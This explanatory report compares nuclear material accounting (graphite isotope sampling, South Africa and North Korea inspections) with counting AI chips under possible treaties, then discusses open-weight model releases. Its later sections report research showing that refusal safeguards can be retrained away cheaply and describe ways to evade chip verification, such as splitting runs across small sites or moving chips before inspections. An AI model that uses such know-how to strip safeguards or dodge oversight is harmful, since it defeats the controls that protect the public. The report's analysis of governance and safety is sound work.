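Even very pure graphite contains traces of other elements, such as calcium. Now and then a calcium-40 nucleus absorbs a neutron and becomes calcium-41, which hardly exists in nature. For a small exposure, the share of nuclei that change is

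share changed ≈ σ × Φ,

where Φ is the total number of neutrons that have crossed each square centimetre and σ, the cross-section, is the effective target area of one nucleus. For calcium-40, σ is about 4.1 × 10⁻²⁵ square centimetres. Over 40 years at half capacity, a graphite reactor might reach a Φ of about 10²², which would turn roughly 0.4 percent of its calcium-40 into calcium-41. Calcium-41 has a half-life of about 100,000 years, so nearly all of it would still be there.

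An inspector drills small samples from several dozen points in the reactor core and measures their isotopes with a mass spectrometer, a machine that sorts atoms by weight. Each measurement gives the neutron exposure at one point. Uranium in the nearby fuel absorbed neutrons from the same source, so a computer model of the reactor can use the exposure to calculate how much plutonium was made there. Adding up the results across the core gives the reactor's lifetime plutonium production.

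Fetter preferred to measure isotopes of calcium and nickel rather than carbon-14, because neutrons make carbon-14 from nitrogen as well as from carbon, and the amount of nitrogen in the graphite changes over the years. Eight parts per million of nitrogen produce as much carbon-14 as all the carbon does. He thought that laboratories could measure the isotopes to within a few percent, but that uncertainty about the reactor's design and operation would limit the plutonium estimate to an accuracy of about 10 percent. Experts had guessed the same figure for the Oppenheimer Panel in 1952, without such a method.

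### The trial at Trawsfynydd

American scientists tested the idea from 1995 to 1997 on a commercial reactor at Trawsfynydd in Wales. *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) reports that the team took 90 samples and measured the proportions of titanium isotopes in them. The operator supplied the reactor's design and fuel history but withheld its plutonium figures, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate* confirms that the scientists made their estimate without them.

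They calculated that the reactor had made 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, with a standard error of 5.2 percent. Their figure was within 0.3 percent of the operator's. Such close agreement was partly luck, because an estimate with a standard error of about 5 percent will usually miss by more. This was a single test at one reactor with a cooperative owner, but the method passed, and the sampling cost only £90,500.

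According to the laboratory's primer, *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method*, inspectors can use the method without a detailed operating history, though having one reduces the error. Wood and colleagues estimated that about 30 well-placed samples would give an error of 7 percent if inspectors knew very little about how the reactor had run, and about 2.5 percent if they had realistic knowledge of its temperatures and fuel.

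They were most interested in Russia, where all 13 reactors that made weapon plutonium used graphite. If each reactor's estimate had an independent error of 5 percent, the errors would partly cancel, and the national total would be accurate to 5/√13, or about 1.4 percent. The actual error is probably larger, because uncertainty about the cross-sections accounts for almost all of the 2.5 percent in their own calculation, and a wrong cross-section would bias every reactor's estimate in the same direction.

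Graphite measurements also provide an estimate only of how much plutonium the reactor made. Chemical plants typically extracted between 95 and 99 percent of it from the fuel, and the exact share is hard to establish afterwards. This adds another 1 or 2 percent to the uncertainty about the separated stock, however good the reactor estimate is.

### Why heavy water and enrichment are harder

Five American production reactors, all at Savannah River, slowed their neutrons with heavy water instead of graphite. Inspectors who sampled nickel in the steel parts of such a reactor would learn only how many neutrons it had produced. These reactors made both plutonium and tritium, and Fetter found it "virtually impossible" to tell from the steel which of the two the neutrons had been used to make. A state could therefore still hide plutonium by falsely claiming to have made tritium.

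Enrichment plants have no neutrons to leave a trace, so Fetter looked at their waste. A tonne of waste containing 0.2 percent uranium-235 might come from making 5.5 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium or 220 kilograms of reactor fuel. In theory, uranium-234, a rare isotope lighter than uranium-235, can distinguish the two. A plant making weapon-grade uranium removes slightly more uranium-234 from the waste, so the waste's ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 is 10 to 12 percent higher.

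The share of uranium-234 in natural ore can vary by more than 10 percent from one mine to another, which is about as large as the effect inspectors are looking for. They therefore need samples of the original ore or of the product. Plants that made both kinds of uranium at once are harder to assess, because the uranium-234 share in their waste falls between the values expected for each kind.

Fetter calculated that concealing a tenth of American production of highly enriched uranium would require hiding 100,000 tonnes of waste. Inspectors could use the slow decay of uranium-235 into other elements to date the remaining waste containers and look for missing years.

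Later researchers looked for evidence of past production in the equipment itself. Uranium gives off alpha particles, which damage the plastic gaskets in an enrichment plant, and enriched uranium gives off more of them. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) reports that heating thin slices of the plastic reveals the damage, even at the dose expected after a plant has made enough uranium for one weapon. In an old plant, inspectors would presumably also need to know when workers last changed the gaskets.

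### Combining records with measurements

An inspector usually has both records and samples, and statisticians have a standard way of combining them, known as Bayesian inference. He begins with the production histories that the records make plausible and gives each a probability. He then calculates how likely the measured isotopes would be under each history, and raises or lowers the probabilities accordingly:

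probability of a history after sampling ∝ probability before × likelihood of the samples.

*Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) applies this kind of reconstruction to the radioactive waste left over from reprocessing. The method compares isotopes of the same element because chemical processing hardly separates them. It can indicate how long the fuel spent in the reactor, and it may work even if the reactor no longer exists. Earlier studies of the method used simulated waste, so there is much less evidence for it than for the graphite method.

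Combining a state's records with physical measurements can mislead an inspector who starts by giving too little probability to forgery. Suppose that the records imply 100 tonnes of plutonium and graphite samples imply 108, each with a standard error of 5 tonnes. An inspector who trusts both equally will average them to get 104 tonnes, with a standard error of about 3.5. If the state forged the records, he has moved his estimate 4 tonnes towards the forged figure and become more confident in that estimate.

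The inspector could first test whether the two figures differ by more than chance would explain. The standard error of the gap between them is about 7 tonnes, so a gap of 8 tonnes would arise by chance roughly a quarter of the time. In this case, a forger could hide 8 tonnes, enough for 1,600 bombs, without giving the inspector good grounds for an accusation. Other kinds of physical evidence would make this harder.

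### South Africa and North Korea

Two small programmes tested inspectors in the early 1990s. South Africa built six uranium bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It admitted this only in March 1993, but then let IAEA inspectors visit the sites, question staff and examine the enrichment plant's daily operating records.

The figures did not agree at first. Inspectors worked through the plant's records and eventually judged that its possible output was consistent with the stock South Africa had declared, though this did not prove that every kilogram was present. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme* calls this kind of accounting "crucial" to the IAEA's verification there, but notes that South Africa also had a remaining discrepancy.

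North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors took samples at its reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and found signs of reprocessing in at least three different years. They could date it because plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has since built up shows when the plutonium was last purified.

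The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) concluded that North Korea was hiding the extent of its past production. The samples showed that its declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. To find out, the IAEA asked in February 1993 to visit two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed the evidence of where each rod had been. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) points out that inspectors must reach the reactor or its fuel after the plutonium has been made, so a state can leave them without evidence by expelling them first. The North Korean reactor's graphite core could still yield an estimate if Pyongyang allowed sampling.

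South Africa's past production was easier to reconstruct because its programme was small. If the country made a tonne of highly enriched uranium, a 5 percent error would have left 50 kilograms in doubt, or two significant quantities. A 5 percent error in the American account would be 43 tonnes of uranium-235, or more than 1,700 significant quantities. North Korea's programme was smaller still, with a reactor that produced about 25 megawatts of heat and could make perhaps 7 kilograms of plutonium in a good year.

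South Africa and North Korea differed mainly in how far they cooperated. South Africa had given up its bombs and wanted other countries to believe it, so its officials had reason to help when the figures did not match, and its good records gave inspectors something to check. In North Korea the inspectors' best evidence came from dust that the operators had failed to clean up. Neither case shows how a large nuclear power would behave, but together they suggest that inspectors cannot account for even a small stock if the government will not answer questions.

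### Today's stocks and the evidence that is disappearing

At the beginning of 2025 the world had about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium and 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, according to IPFM. Most of the plutonium is civilian or otherwise set aside. Of the 140 tonnes in weapons or available for them, Russia has about 88 and the United States 38.4. France has about 6 tonnes, Britain 3.2 and China about 3.

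The American and British figures rest on published accounts, but Russia has kept its production secret, so the estimate of its highly enriched uranium is uncertain by 120 tonnes either way. For Russian plutonium, Wood and colleagues cite estimates of 125 and 150 tonnes, both given by the Russian expert Anatoli Diakov within a few weeks in 1995. He later stood by the lower one. The 25-tonne difference would be enough for 5,000 bombs at 5 kilograms each.

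Russian officials may not know the exact total either. In 2002 Wood and colleagues understood that some production sites had lost or destroyed records, and that the only comprehensive accounts were financial records of the plutonium that the atomic ministry had transferred to the military. Several reactors had leaked cooling water, which can carry fresh impurities into the graphite and partly reset its record of past production. At one reactor, workers had poured concrete over the core.

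Taking a core apart would do more harm. The isotopes would survive in each block, but inspectors would also need to know where each one had stood in the reactor. Russia planned to leave its shut-down cores intact, which would still allow inspectors to examine them later. Waste is also becoming less accessible. By 2009 the United States had sent 4.8 tonnes of plutonium to a deep repository in New Mexico, where it would be very difficult to measure again.

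Fetter also warned that a state with newer plants probably kept its records in computer files, which it could alter without leaving a trace, unlike ink on paper. SIPRI finds that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less open about their arsenals. It also finds that a source of official data on deployed weapons ended in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired.

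### How far the claim of 1955 holds

States still cannot account exactly for all the fissile material they have made. After 18 months of work on its own archives, the UK Ministry of Defence concluded in 2000 that no nuclear state would ever account for its material "with absolute accuracy and without possibility of error or doubt". It nevertheless thought the accounting worthwhile, because other countries have some reason to believe a declared stock that is consistent with past production.

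The uncertainty can now be estimated, and inspectors can reduce it. If they sampled every Russian production reactor and achieved an error of 2.5 percent, the uncertainty about plutonium production would be 3 to 4 tonnes, instead of the 25 tonnes between Diakov's two estimates. Such measurements would rule out a hidden stock of thousands of bombs, but 3 to 4 tonnes is still enough plutonium for 600 to 750. That might be acceptable to countries that openly keep large forces, but not to countries that plan to keep none.

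Decades of further production have also made American plutonium harder to account for, measured in bombs, with the best methods available today than it would have been with the crude methods of 1955. At the end of 1954, the 10 percent error that experts then thought possible would have left an estimated 88 American plutonium bombs in doubt. By 1994, American reactors had made 103.4 tonnes of plutonium. An error of 2.5 percent in that total, a quarter as large in percentage terms, would leave more than 500 bombs in doubt.

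## Whether existing stocks of AI chips can still be counted

Governments that wanted to limit the training of large AI models would face a version of the 1955 question. To train a model, a developer runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to set its internal parameters. If states agreed today to ban the largest training runs, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each state already had, because undeclared chips could be used secretly for banned training. No such agreement exists, but researchers have drafted several, some of which borrow directly from nuclear inspection.

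### Why chips are the unit of account

A chip, unlike software or data, can be in only one place at a time, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces the silicon wafers for the leading designs and the packaging that joins each chip to its memory, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Inspectors could therefore check the number of chips sold against the wafers, packaging and memory used to make them, much as they would check a reactor's plutonium against its uranium. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

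Chips also use a lot of electricity. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI equates to about 1.7 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100, so a cluster of 100,000 would need roughly 110 megawatts. Nearly all of this power turns into heat, and analysts recognise large AI data centres in satellite images by the cooling equipment around them and on their roofs, according to TechSpot.

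### How many chips exist

Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and a chip twice as fast counts as two.

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Growth in computing capacity has since slowed slightly, to 2.6 times a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026). At that rate, the total would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026. The American plutonium stockpile took four years, from 1950 to 1954, to grow 2.6 times, according to the design-data estimate.

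Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and news stories, because chip companies do not consistently publish exact figures. In most of its ranges, the high figure is about twice the low one. Inspectors who could read Nvidia's and TSMC's order books would estimate sales much more accurately. For chips made in China, foreign inspectors would depend on Chinese records, as each side in 1955 would have depended on its adversary's. About 72 percent of the computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

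Many of the AI chips that have been sold are not yet in use. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, assuming that installation takes three to six months. The other 4 to 8 million, or 20 to 40 percent of the world's stock, would have been in warehouses, on their way to customers or in unfinished buildings. If a treaty had required states to declare their chips then, a state could have left some out by claiming that they had not arrived.

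Outsiders have also traced only about half of the working chips to specific buildings. Epoch AI locates data centres from satellite images, public permits and other open sources. Its database covered an estimated 46 percent of deployed capacity on 3 December 2026, though Epoch AI gives a range of 30 to 79 percent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because the database focuses on large, recent sites, most of them American.

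### Smuggled and missing chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have supplied some of the chips that Chinese buyers could not get legally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. An inspector who checked a Chinese declaration only against legal imports and domestic production could miss that third of China's chips.

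Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. It is encouraging that the results agree, but they do so partly because both estimates use some of the same cases. The first method also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's middle guess is 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80 percent.

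An earlier estimate, for 2024 alone, was even less certain. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled that year but could not exclude a figure as low as 20,000 or as high as 800,000. Its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS (2025) called these data "patchy and likely unreliable".

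Some of the gaps resemble a nuclear inventory difference. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 are 37 percent of its imports, compared with 2.5 percent in the American plutonium account. Nobody has proved that they went to China. Customs records also disagree. China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. To leave no trace, smugglers have to falsify records in both countries.

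### How many training runs the missing chips could support

The formula for hidden bombs carries over to chips:

possible hidden runs = unaccounted chips ÷ chips needed for a banned run.

The number needed depends on the size of the run and how long the developer is willing to wait:

chips needed = total operations ÷ (operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds).

A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 20,000 H100s, assuming that the chips achieve 30 percent of their peak speed and the run lasts 100 days. On the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, needs about 2,000. The two larger clusters in the table match the biggest single data centres Epoch AI had identified in September 2024 and June 2025. The last three columns treat all smuggled chips as unaccounted for.

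| Chips needed (H100-equivalents) | Power needed | Runs with 290,000 hidden | Runs with 660,000 hidden | Runs with 1.6 million hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 335 MW | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 110 MW | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| 20,000 | 22 MW | 15 | 33 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 2 MW | 145 | 330 | 800 |

A treaty that banned only runs on the scale of the largest data centres of 2025 could come close to working despite the present uncertainty about how many chips exist. The size of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since 2024, so a ban on only today's largest runs would be even easier to check. If the limit were 10²⁵ operations, the same uncertainty would leave room for hundreds of secret runs.

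The table probably exaggerates what buyers of smuggled chips could do. Many sellers trade chips by the dozen or in lots of a few hundred, and a buyer would have to gather thousands and connect them with fast networking equipment before training a large model. But training doesn't use up chips the way a bomb uses up its plutonium, so 20,000 hidden chips could complete three runs of 10²⁶ operations in a year. A patient developer could also use half as many chips for twice as long.

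### Why chips are easier to account for than plutonium

Rapid growth helps inspectors in one respect. Because the stock tripled in 2025, two-thirds of the chips that existed at the end of the year had been sold that year. The sellers still had the invoices, and most of the people who had signed them were still available to answer questions. In the American plutonium account, by contrast, 68 percent of the gap dated from before the late 1960s.

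Chips also wear out or become too slow to be worth running. Epoch AI puts their typical life at three to six years, whereas plutonium lasts for millennia. If governments recorded every new chip from 2027, most of the unrecorded ones would be out of service by the early 2030s. Recording new chips would therefore eventually remove most of the uncertainty about existing stocks, while a fissile cut-off could only stop it from growing.

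Experts disagree about how long chips last, though, and a treaty would change how long they stay in use. Companies retire working chips because they can buy better ones. A government that couldn't legally buy more would have good reason to repair its old chips and keep some as spares.

The biggest difference is that stored chips, unlike a stored plutonium core, are harmless until someone switches them on. Training a model takes months of power and cooling, so looking for an illegal cluster is more like looking for a secret reactor than for a secret bomb. Inspectors have a fair chance of finding a cluster that draws 110 megawatts, but one that draws 2 megawatts would fit inside an ordinary industrial building and attract little attention.

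### Why fewer chips may be enough

A developer could divide a large training run among many smaller sites. Fifty sites with 2,000 chips each would have the same nominal capacity as one site with 100,000, and none of them would stand out on a satellite image. Training would be less efficient, because the chips constantly exchange results and long-distance links are much slower than the cables inside a building. Inspectors might also notice the traffic between sites. But a treaty that counted only chips at large sites would miss the chips at these smaller ones.

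A developer doesn't need to own its chips or keep them in its own country. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. This gave Anthropic control of one of the world's largest clusters without anyone moving a chip. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

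Better algorithms are the hardest problem for a chip count, because they reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. If they cut it by two-thirds each year, a rate invented for illustration, a model that took 100,000 chips to train would take about 3,700 three years later. A hidden stock of 660,000 chips could then support nearly 180 such training runs instead of 7. Some of those chips would have failed from age by then, but probably not enough to compensate. Ageing would matter more if algorithms improved more slowly.

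Plutonium was a much steadier unit for inspectors, because the amount needed for a bomb has changed far less since 1945. A count of H100-equivalents misses some improvements, even for chips already in service. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, because memory and the links between chips matter as well as arithmetic speed. That finding concerns running models, not training them, but it shows how the total counted under a treaty could match the total declared even as the machines became more useful.

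### Proposals for registries and inspection

Most proposals begin with a registry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one in which every owner would tell a central regulator which chips it has and where they are, and each sale would update the entry. The first registrations would be the treaty's baseline. Inspectors could then track each chip by its serial number, which nobody can do with plutonium that a plant has melted and mixed.

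*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds an incentive to register. Under its "Secure Chips Agreement", countries could buy large numbers of advanced chips only after an international agency had found them compliant. A country that already had a large stock, or could make its own chips, would lose less by staying out.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and would station inspectors permanently at declared clusters, comparing them to the resident inspectors the American nuclear regulator keeps at power plants. The draft accepts that owners have legitimate reasons to keep using existing chips, such as running chatbots already in service. Inspectors would therefore check what the chips were doing. They could repeat part of a declared computation and compare the results, which should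 not match if the owner had secretly trained a model instead.

The draft also proposes adding monitoring devices or remote off switches to chips made before any agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using new firmware and operating licences to let existing chips run models but make them of little use for training. Both ideas would work only on chips that owners had declared, a limit they share with Bowie's 1953 plan for remote storage.

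*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, draws most directly on nuclear practice. It adopts the IAEA's distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one. A registry and on-site checks can show that a declaration is correct. Showing that it is complete raises the past-production problem again and requires evidence from outside the declared sites. The paper proposes six layers of verification, some using features of the chips or devices attached to them, and others relying on people, including whistleblowers. The use of whistleblowers resembles Melman's "inspection by the people", which may suit chips better than it suited plutonium because a large cluster needs technicians for as long as it runs.

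Critics of the nuclear comparison point to physical differences. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that instruments can detect nuclear material at a border because it is radioactive, and chips are not. This difference is real, but it matters less than it seems to, because Fetter and colleagues found that a well-shielded uranium core would emit little radiation. The same paper cites Vermeer, who compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering and concluded that none of them is a perfect model. The more serious objection is probably political. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concedes that shared export controls would be hard to protect against a country that later decided to break the agreement, and by then it would already have the chips.

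### The rules in force and the pending bills

No government has rules designed to produce a complete count of chips. American export rules come closest, but they mainly control who may buy or use chips. Since January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has considered exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The conditions include testing in the United States and safeguards on remote use, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In guidance issued in May, BIS (2026) confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate.

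A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended these controls to renting. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting round the shipment limits by using data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned companies.

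"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, calculated by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At 30 percent of peak speed, that many chips would need about eight and a half months for 10²⁵ operations and seven years for 10²⁶. The limit also applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, which partly closes the loophole of splitting a run among sites. The limit still depends on what the exporter knows about the customer.

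The rule also applies to some chips sold before it existed. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat works only on operators that expect to need more American chips.

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to verify where their chips are through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that responds to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. A chip that does not respond may have been smuggled, broken or switched off. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's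 tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately they could meet them.

The bill is one of three on chip security that senators may add to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding stronger chip restrictions to it, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports.

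How much the bill would add to a count depends on its details. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the version that a House committee passed in March for requiring only "periodic" inspections, even where the government chooses inspection as the method. An owner who knows the inspection date can move chips beforehand or borrow some to fill the racks. That version would also give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the first requirements, which would apply to chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country. Chips already abroad would therefore seem to be exempt as long as they stayed with the same owner in the same place.

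## Released model weights and know-how as points of no return

A training run produces a file of weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an answer. Anyone with the file can run the model without repeating the training. Even a complete registry of chips would therefore do little to contain a model's abilities once its developer had published the weights.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, copy, alter and run the model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take it down, which deters casual users. Determined users can still find copies that others have saved or reposted, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts. The developer cannot correct flaws in those copies. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*,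 Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call release "one-directional", because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues work for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models.

Unlike model weights, fissile material is scarce, and an owner who gives away a kilogram has a kilogram less. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). At one byte per parameter, its weights fill 3 terabytes, which fit on a single hard drive and cross a gigabit connection in under seven hours. Inspectors could not draw up a material balance for weights, because the number of copies can grow without any production. Download counts would not help, since one download can lead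 to any number of copies.

Running such a model is harder than storing it, since three terabytes of weights would fill the memory of about 38 H100 chips. That is still far fewer chips than any large training run needs. Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced groups to be able to modify the largest open models, but one skilled group can alter a model and repost it for people who could not have altered it themselves.

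### How long an ability stays closed

Closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, are still ahead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the date each major open model's weights were released with the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind at publication |
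|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows until the next open release, and by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Using a different index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026.

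General indexes may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to questions they can see. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind on Raschka's index. But on the joint British and American test of hacking ability in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

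Open models have nevertheless been improving quickly at hacking. In July 2026 AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated that they were 4 to 7 months behind closed models, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry reached a similar figure for Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model matched Anthropic's closed model from June in tests on three simulated computer networks. So about five months after Anthropic's model came out, anyone could download one that performed similarly on these tests.

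AISI treats this gap as advance notice. Software companies can use the time to fix flaws that closed models find, and firms that sell synthetic DNA can improve how they screen orders. Five months is long enough to patch a web browser, but probably too short to replace every water company's control systems.

A government cannot extend this period by regulating only its own developers. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four key open-weight releases for 2026 up to August, all from two Chinese companies, Z.AI and Moonshot. Alibaba and DeepSeek also publish weights, as do Meta, OpenAI and Amazon in the United States. An ability becomes public as soon as any of these companies releases a model that has it.

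### Whether built-in safeguards last

The developer of a closed model can screen requests and answers and suspend abusive users. Once people run a model on their own machines, only the safeguards in its weights remain. Developers usually add these by training a finished model to refuse harmful requests or suppress what it has learnt. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training can consistently undo such methods in several hundred steps or fewer.

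O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning dangerous material. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), using an automatic filter to remove documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons. At its strictest, the filter removed about 8 percent of the main training text. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biology and about as well as before on other subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and none of the defences in the study withstood a combination of attacks.

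*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for ten thousand steps would cost less than 100 dollars. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable data and the skill to use it.

Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, excluding viral proteins from the training data for some of them. The larger the model, the more filtering limited its knowledge of viruses. From the smallest size to the largest, filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as unfiltered models at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99 percent as much on other proteins. Retraining the largest filtered model to restore its lost performance cost 47 to 79 dollars.

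The cost of retraining also rose with model size. If it rose only in proportion, retraining a model a thousand times larger, about the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, would cost roughly $50,000 to $80,000. This is a crude extrapolation from protein models to language models. A price in that range would deter many amateurs but wouldn't stop a state or a well-funded criminal group.

Researchers may be able to make retraining even more expensive. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and actively suppressed medical knowledge while training models of up to 1 billion parameters. At that size, matching an unfiltered model through retraining took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to O'Brien's models, the cost would rise from under 100 dollars to under 2,000. All these experiments used models hundreds of times smaller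 than the largest open ones, so nobody yet knows how well the methods work at full size.

Developers have started to remove abilities from models before release. Moonshot said in October that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks before publishing the weights. AISI still found it as capable as Anthropic's June model, although its tests do not show how much stronger the model would have been without this change.

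### The dispute over testing before release

Because nobody can recall a released model, many safety researchers want developers to show that a model is safe before they publish it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says open weights have "no undo button" and warns against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues say developers should assess the risks before releasing open models, and should test what a model can do after someone has removed its protections. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for tests under malicious retraining.

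Defenders of openness answer that the proper comparison is with a world that already has search engines, textbooks and earlier models. They want to measure marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk after the release − risk from what is already available.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges, citing Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, that it is unclear how much risk open models add beyond that of closed models. OpenAI made this kind of comparison in August 2025, before it published its gpt-oss models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that rival open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well on practical questions about dangerous biology. OpenAI still concluded that its release could add to the biological capabilities available to the public.

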